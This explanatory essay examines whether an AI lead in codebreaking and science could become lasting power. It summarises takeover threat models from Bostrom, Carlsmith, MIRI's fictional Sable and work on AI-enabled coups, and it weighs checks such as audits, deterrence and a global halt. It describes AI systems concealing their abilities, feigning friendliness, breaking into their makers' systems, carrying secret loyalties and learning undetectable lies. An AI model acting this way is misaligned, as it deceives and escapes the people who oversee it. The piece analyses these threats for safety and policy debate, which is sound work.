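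A month later, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so asking them to check it would not have solved these problems.

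AI is getting better at open-ended work, though. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and asks human judges whether a client would accept the results. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out, though it still failed on most of them. The gap between checkable and open-ended work could keep growing even while AI improves at both. Scientists may not need AI to have good judgement if people supply it, but people would then become the slow part of the project. The pace of science would also depend heavily on how quickly universities buy robots, regulators accept new kinds of evidence and companies build factories.

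### Which fields would move first

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect less acceleration in particle physics and drug development. The next table shows roughly how long one test takes in different fields.

| Field | What a test needs | Time for one test |
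|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and codebreaking | A computer | Seconds to days |
| AI research | Large numbers of chips | Hours to months |
| Chemistry and materials | Ingredients, instruments and robots | Hours to weeks |
| Cell biology | Living cells | Days to weeks |
| Medicine | Patients and official approval | Months to years |
| Particle physics | Sometimes a new collider | Up to decades |

Good data and clear measures of success matter too. Protein design is ahead of most of biology because AI can learn from a large public database and laboratories can quickly measure whether a new protein sticks to its target. Research on ageing has neither advantage. Amodei suggests that it most needs a reliable measure of ageing that shows within months whether a treatment is working. In particle physics, theorists already have more theories than they can choose between using the existing data. CERN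 approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. AI could probably shorten the design of the next collider more than its construction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century of progress in a decade is possible even if some fields are slow, because they measure the average across all fields. But that average doesn't show which fields advance, and a century of progress in mathematics would not cure any disease unless someone turned it into a treatment and tested it. A tenfold speed-up seems plausible where AI can run and check its own tests. In medicine it would require smarter researchers, much better models of the human body, and faster approval, and nobody has demonstrated the last two on the scale required.

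Codebreaking is in the top row of the table, so AI could break an important code years before it transformed medicine or manufacturing. Quantum computers are further down, because engineers have to build and measure each new chip.

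## How a lead in codebreaking and science could become lasting power

If AI breaks an important code years before it transforms medicine or manufacturing, whoever controls the AI will know much more than their rivals for a while, but will have little advantage in what they can build. Codebreaking is a fairly small part of most writers' arguments about AI and power, which consider a wider set of abilities.

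### Four versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

- improving its own intelligence
- planning toward distant goals
- manipulating people
- hacking, to steal money and hardware or escape human control
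- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance
- earning money.

In Bostrom's terms, an AI has a superpower only if it is much better at a task than the rest of civilisation combined. Codebreaking would come under the hacking superpower. Bostrom thought an AI with one superpower might use it to gain the others, then prepare in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally act in the open.

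*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises Nick Bostrom's view of when a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. He thought this would depend mostly on the gap between the leading project and the next. In the historical examples he looked at, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead, which he thought could be enough if AI improved very quickly.

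The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that more intelligence doesn't always bring more power. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, with no spectacular effect on the world. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

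1. People will be able to build AI agents that plan well and understand power (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%).
4. Some agents will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as over $1 trillion (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
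6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises produces an overall estimate of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. The fifth premise is about turning ability into lasting power. He originally thought that even if AI were already doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage, people would more likely than not stop it in time.

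Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI, where both work, expects superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century. Their book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because a proof would attract too much attention. Sable later breaks into its maker's computers and replaces a smaller model with one it prefers. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, describes the story as deliberately slow and easy to follow, and says that a leap as sudden as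 the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 would also have been plausible.

Claude helped to prove the real Riemann hypothesis in public about a year after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. That model was not hiding its skill at mathematics, but this is weak evidence about what other models might hide. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether an AI that turned against humanity would succeed.

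Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about people using AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they point out that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI could replace them. They identify three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a secret loyalty that an insider has built in, and a few people having exclusive access to AI that is very good at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking. A secret codebreaking ability would be an example of the third.

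The part these arguments share, applied to codebreaking and science, looks like this:

1. One holder becomes much better than anyone else at mathematics and research.
2. The holder uses this to get into other people's systems, or to invent technology they can't match.
3. The holder turns that access or technology into money, weapons, computing power or obedient people.
4. All this happens before rivals catch up or defenders respond.
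5. The holder reaches a position that nobody else can reverse.

If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 17% chance of happening. At 90% each, the chance would be 59%. But a low figure for codebreaking isn't much reassurance about AI in general, because a holder who never broke a code might still reach the third step another way, such as through persuasion or honest business.

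### How far ahead the leaders are

The best public evidence compares closed models, which only their makers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Source | What it measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
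| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months |

Nobody has published a similar figure for codebreaking. Barry's figure is probably the closest, and it suggests that leads may last longer in specialised skills than in general ability. The table also leaves out models that companies have not released, including the ones that found the weaknesses reported to the US government. But the gap between the top two companies seems much shorter. OpenAI reportedly replicated Anthropic's elliptic-curve finding in about a month.

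A lead of three or four months is worth more when progress is faster, as Carlsmith points out. By Mozilla's calculation, a lag of 4.4 months meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which is useful but unlikely to lead to world domination. The next table shows how the leader's advantage in task length depends on how quickly task length doubles.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
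|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's figure for closed models) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3.6 months (METR's figure, November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 91 | 8,192 |

The last two rows are hypothetical, but people have such cases in mind when they argue that a short lead could be enough if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and each doubles its speed of research when it reaches a certain point. By the time the second company reaches that point, the first has done work that would previously have taken six months. The second is still three months behind, but has twice as much work to catch up on. If this happened several times, the leader could briefly have technology far ahead of everyone else's.

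Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2014 that such a lead would be enough to give a small group lasting power. In his contribution to Grace's summary, he estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. AI companies have since grown much larger, and one spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain in productivity to have the same effect.

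The commenter diegocaleiro replied that a group wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it, or control something small but vital, such as the main armies. Christiano thought theft would hurt a rich AI company more often than help it, since governments could confiscate what it owned. But he allowed that if some resource suddenly became far more valuable than anyone had expected, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with most of them.

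A working attack on a widely used encryption method might cost a few million dollars to find and open systems worth trillions. Its owner would have to use it to gain more lasting power before people replaced the encryption.

### Whether a lead can be kept

A lead of several months disappears immediately if a rival steals the model. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expected protecting weights from the most capable governments to take years and probably require help from national security agencies. Two and a half years later, AI companies are still largely responsible for their own security.

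A model's weights are at least large, which helps the defender. If a model is two terabytes and the company limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, copying it over the network takes 23 days, and somebody may notice. A mathematical attack on a code might fit on a few pages that an employee could photograph or remember. The attack is therefore much harder to guard than the model that found it, even though it may be more dangerous in the short term.

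Defenders have the same tools as attackers and sometimes get them first, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. But almost seven months after Anthropic announced that model, most of the flaws it had reported in open-source software still had no known fix. Some of the reports were recent, so the final share of fixes will be higher, but seven months, about as long as the lead Barry found in cybersecurity, wasn't enough time for defenders to fix everything.

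### A state

A government can turn the ability to break encryption into access to information more easily than anyone else. It can order or persuade companies to hand over what they find, and it may already have years of recorded messages to decrypt. It also has police, soldiers and diplomats who can act on what it learns.

History suggests that codebreaking brings much less control than one might expect. The CIA could read Iranian messages through Crypto AG, but it still concluded in an August 1978 assessment that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even "pre-revolutionary" situation. The Shah left the country five months later. The CIA could not have learned of the danger from his government's messages, because his government hadn't understood it either.

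A monopoly on a powerful weapon has also failed to give lasting control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. One commenter on Grace's summary argued that the United States could have dominated the world if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany, and would probably have survived atomic bombing too. The United States never tried this before its monopoly ended.

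Today a state that wanted a position nobody could reverse would have to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. Suppose a rival has 100 missiles and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 100 is only 37%. If the chance of stopping each missile rises to 99.9%, the chance of stopping them all is 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. Reading the rival's messages would help the attacker plan, but wouldn't stop a submarine from firing. New sensors or missile defences might protect the attacker, if AI could invent them, but the attacker would have to build and test them, probably on a scale that rivals could see.

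A government may find it easier to gain and keep power over its own citizens than over foreign rivals. A rival that suspects a code is weak can replace it, but a government can forbid its citizens to do so. It also does not need a secret breakthrough to read their messages, because it can make companies give it access. Reading all of those messages used to take more staff than any police force could afford. With AI to read and sort them, a government could find opponents before they had time to organise.

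### A company, or a few people inside a state

An AI company would probably be the first to have a new codebreaking ability, but it has no army and operates in a country's territory. If it robbed banks or emptied bitcoin addresses, the government could arrest its staff and switch off its computers. If it made money legally, the government could tax it, regulate it or take it over. Bostrom expected governments to watch AI projects closely, and perhaps take control of them, once they understood what was at stake. This fits what happened in autumn 2026, when the US government asked the leading companies to stop their cryptography research and at least some reportedly did.

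A company would therefore have its best chance of lasting power if the government supported it, or if some of the company's leaders joined a group inside the government. Such a group would already include people in official positions, but it would need the rest of the state to obey it.

Turning such a lead into lasting power is usually the hard part. In August 1991 the head of the KGB and the Soviet defence minister, who between them controlled the country's main spy agency and its army, tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the plotters' ability to listen to phone calls did not help them overcome that refusal.

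Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI will remove this obstacle. If drones and robots do most of the fighting and AI systems do most of the administration, a few people who control their instructions might not need anyone else's consent. Codebreaking would then also matter more, because a machine that accepts any order with a valid signature will obey whoever can forge the signature, whereas a human officer can still question or refuse a properly signed order to attack parliament.

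As governments automate their forces, access to military computer systems gives a group more power to coerce people. That power is still limited in most countries, where people fly the planes and guard the prisons. Governments can keep it limited by requiring several people to confirm important orders, or by building military AI that refuses illegal ones. But a group that did take over could be very hard to remove. Dictators have always had to worry that their guards would change sides, and AI guards trained to be loyal might never do so.

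### An AI acting against its makers

An AI system would start with fewer resources than any other possible holder of such a lead. It would have no legal rights, property or body, and it would run on computers that other people could turn off. To get more resources, it would have to gain access to them without its makers noticing, or persuade its makers to hand them over.

Carlsmith goes through the ways it might do this and finds a limit to each:

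- Hacking could bring in money and computing power, but success depends on how good defences are by then, and other AI systems will be helping the defenders.
- Extra computing power would let the AI run more copies of itself, but chips will be in high demand, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Paying, persuading or threatening people could get physical work done, though each person involved might report it.
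- Automated factories and weapons would be easier to take over than ones that need human workers, so the danger depends on how many there are.
- New technology could change the balance, but developing it may take laboratories and experiments that are hard to hide.

Breaking a common code would make the first of these much easier but wouldn't remove the others. An AI that could sign its own software updates might spread to many machines, but people would still control the power stations.

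MIRI thinks such limits would not hold for long. It imagines superintelligence as at least a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. It accepts that technology wouldn't advance equally fast, because experiments take time. But it expects the AI to plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which it could build and test quickly. However, nobody has shown that careful thought can replace most experiments.

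Secrecy is the AI's other main advantage. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide what it can do until it can strike decisively or people can't manage without it. Earlier, weaker systems might reveal the danger through incidents that Carlsmith calls "warning shots". He thinks these could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, but that they might not be enough. If developers punish a model for lying, they may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable models would then cause fewer incidents, and people might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

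An AI also wouldn't have to fight humanity as a whole. In the discussion of Grace's summary, a commenter gave the example of Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that he had much help from disease and from local people who hated the Aztecs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like an ordinary war in which it advised one side. People might realise only afterward that the AI had won.

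Carlsmith points out that people could lose control without any single AI dominating. Chimpanzees have no say in the human world, even though no one person rules it. If AI systems ran most of science, industry and defence, people could end up powerless without any AI ever having a decisive strategic advantage. Codebreaking would hardly matter in that case, because people would have given the systems access themselves.

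An AI would also have less reason than a human group to hesitate. Few governments would accept a 50% chance of ruling the world if failure meant their own destruction. An AI that cared only about some distant goal might accept those odds. This makes an attempt more likely, though no more likely to succeed.

### Checks and what they cost

People have proposed many ways to stop anyone from turning a lead into lasting power. The next table compares six of them.

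| Check | What it is meant to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Hidden abilities and secret loyalties | More people know the secrets |
| Sharing findings with several governments | One government keeping a break for itself | More chances of a leak |
| Limits on internal use | A few insiders using the best model unobserved | Slower research, including on safety |
| Delayed training | Defenders running out of time | Rivals who don't wait catch up |
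| Deterrence between states | One state racing to dominate the rest | Sabotage or war, possibly by mistake |
| A worldwide halt | Anyone building superintelligence | Lost benefits, and very intrusive enforcement |

Audits probably work better on people than on AI. An auditor can check records of who used a model and for what. It is harder to find out whether a model would seize power if it could. MIRI compares this to testing a politician's honesty by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. The public may also have to trust an auditor's findings without being able to check them, as with METR's study of Anthropic.

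A secret soon becomes hard to keep as more governments learn it. If each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 23% with five governments and 40% with ten. But a company could warn governments which code to replace without telling them how to break it. Each government could make some test keys, and the company could show that the break is real by recovering them.

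Limits on internal use matter because a company's own staff usually get the strongest models first, sometimes without the safeguards in the customer versions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to train their models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, and to ensure that no executive can secretly disable this refusal. Requiring two people to approve sensitive work is easy to adopt, but it fails if both are involved in the plot.

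The value of a delay depends on whether rivals also delay. If a company is 93 days ahead and waits six weeks while its rivals keep working, it gives up nearly half its lead. Six weeks also gives defenders very little time. A short delay makes most sense when the company has a particular job to finish, such as securing its own computers before it trains a model worth stealing.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with their premise that superintelligence would threaten the power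 of everyone who isn't developing it, and that even the prospect of it would be highly destabilising.

Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model for deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded. The country would therefore need to know how far its rival had got, and deterrence would fail if the rival hid its lead. If both sides could read each other's messages, neither could easily hide a project, but if only one could, it would see sabotage coming and could prepare for it. A frightened government might also attack a project that was nowhere near success.

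MIRI doesn't trust any arrangement that lets someone build artificial superintelligence (ASI), because it doesn't think the builder would stay in charge. In its words, "you don't thereby 'have' an ASI; rather, the ASI has you". It wants governments to stop development everywhere, starting by creating an "off switch". Governments would track the most powerful chips and allow advanced AI work only at a limited number of monitored sites.

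### When a check becomes a source of power

Several of these checks would also concentrate power. A government that can shut down every advanced AI project could choose to spare its own. If only people with an American security clearance may study codebreaking, as the NSA is reportedly considering, fewer outsiders will be able to scrutinise the agency's work. Deterrence leaves the decision to states that can attack a foreign data centre, though the consequences affect everyone.

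Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think putting all advanced AI development into a single project would make a coup more likely, because no rival project would have similarly strong models to resist it. Spreading the same ability among many projects makes a coup harder, but gives more people the chance to misuse the ability or lose control of it. A reasonable compromise might be to spread defensive tools widely and restrict working attacks to a few organisations that watch one another, though it isn't always possible to separate the two.

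In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected to be outvoted. An off switch for AI would raise the same question of who gets a vote. If five governments shared one and any three could use it, no single government could abuse it, but three allies could use it against the other two. If all five had to agree, nobody could abuse it, but a government that was racing ahead could block the others from stopping it.
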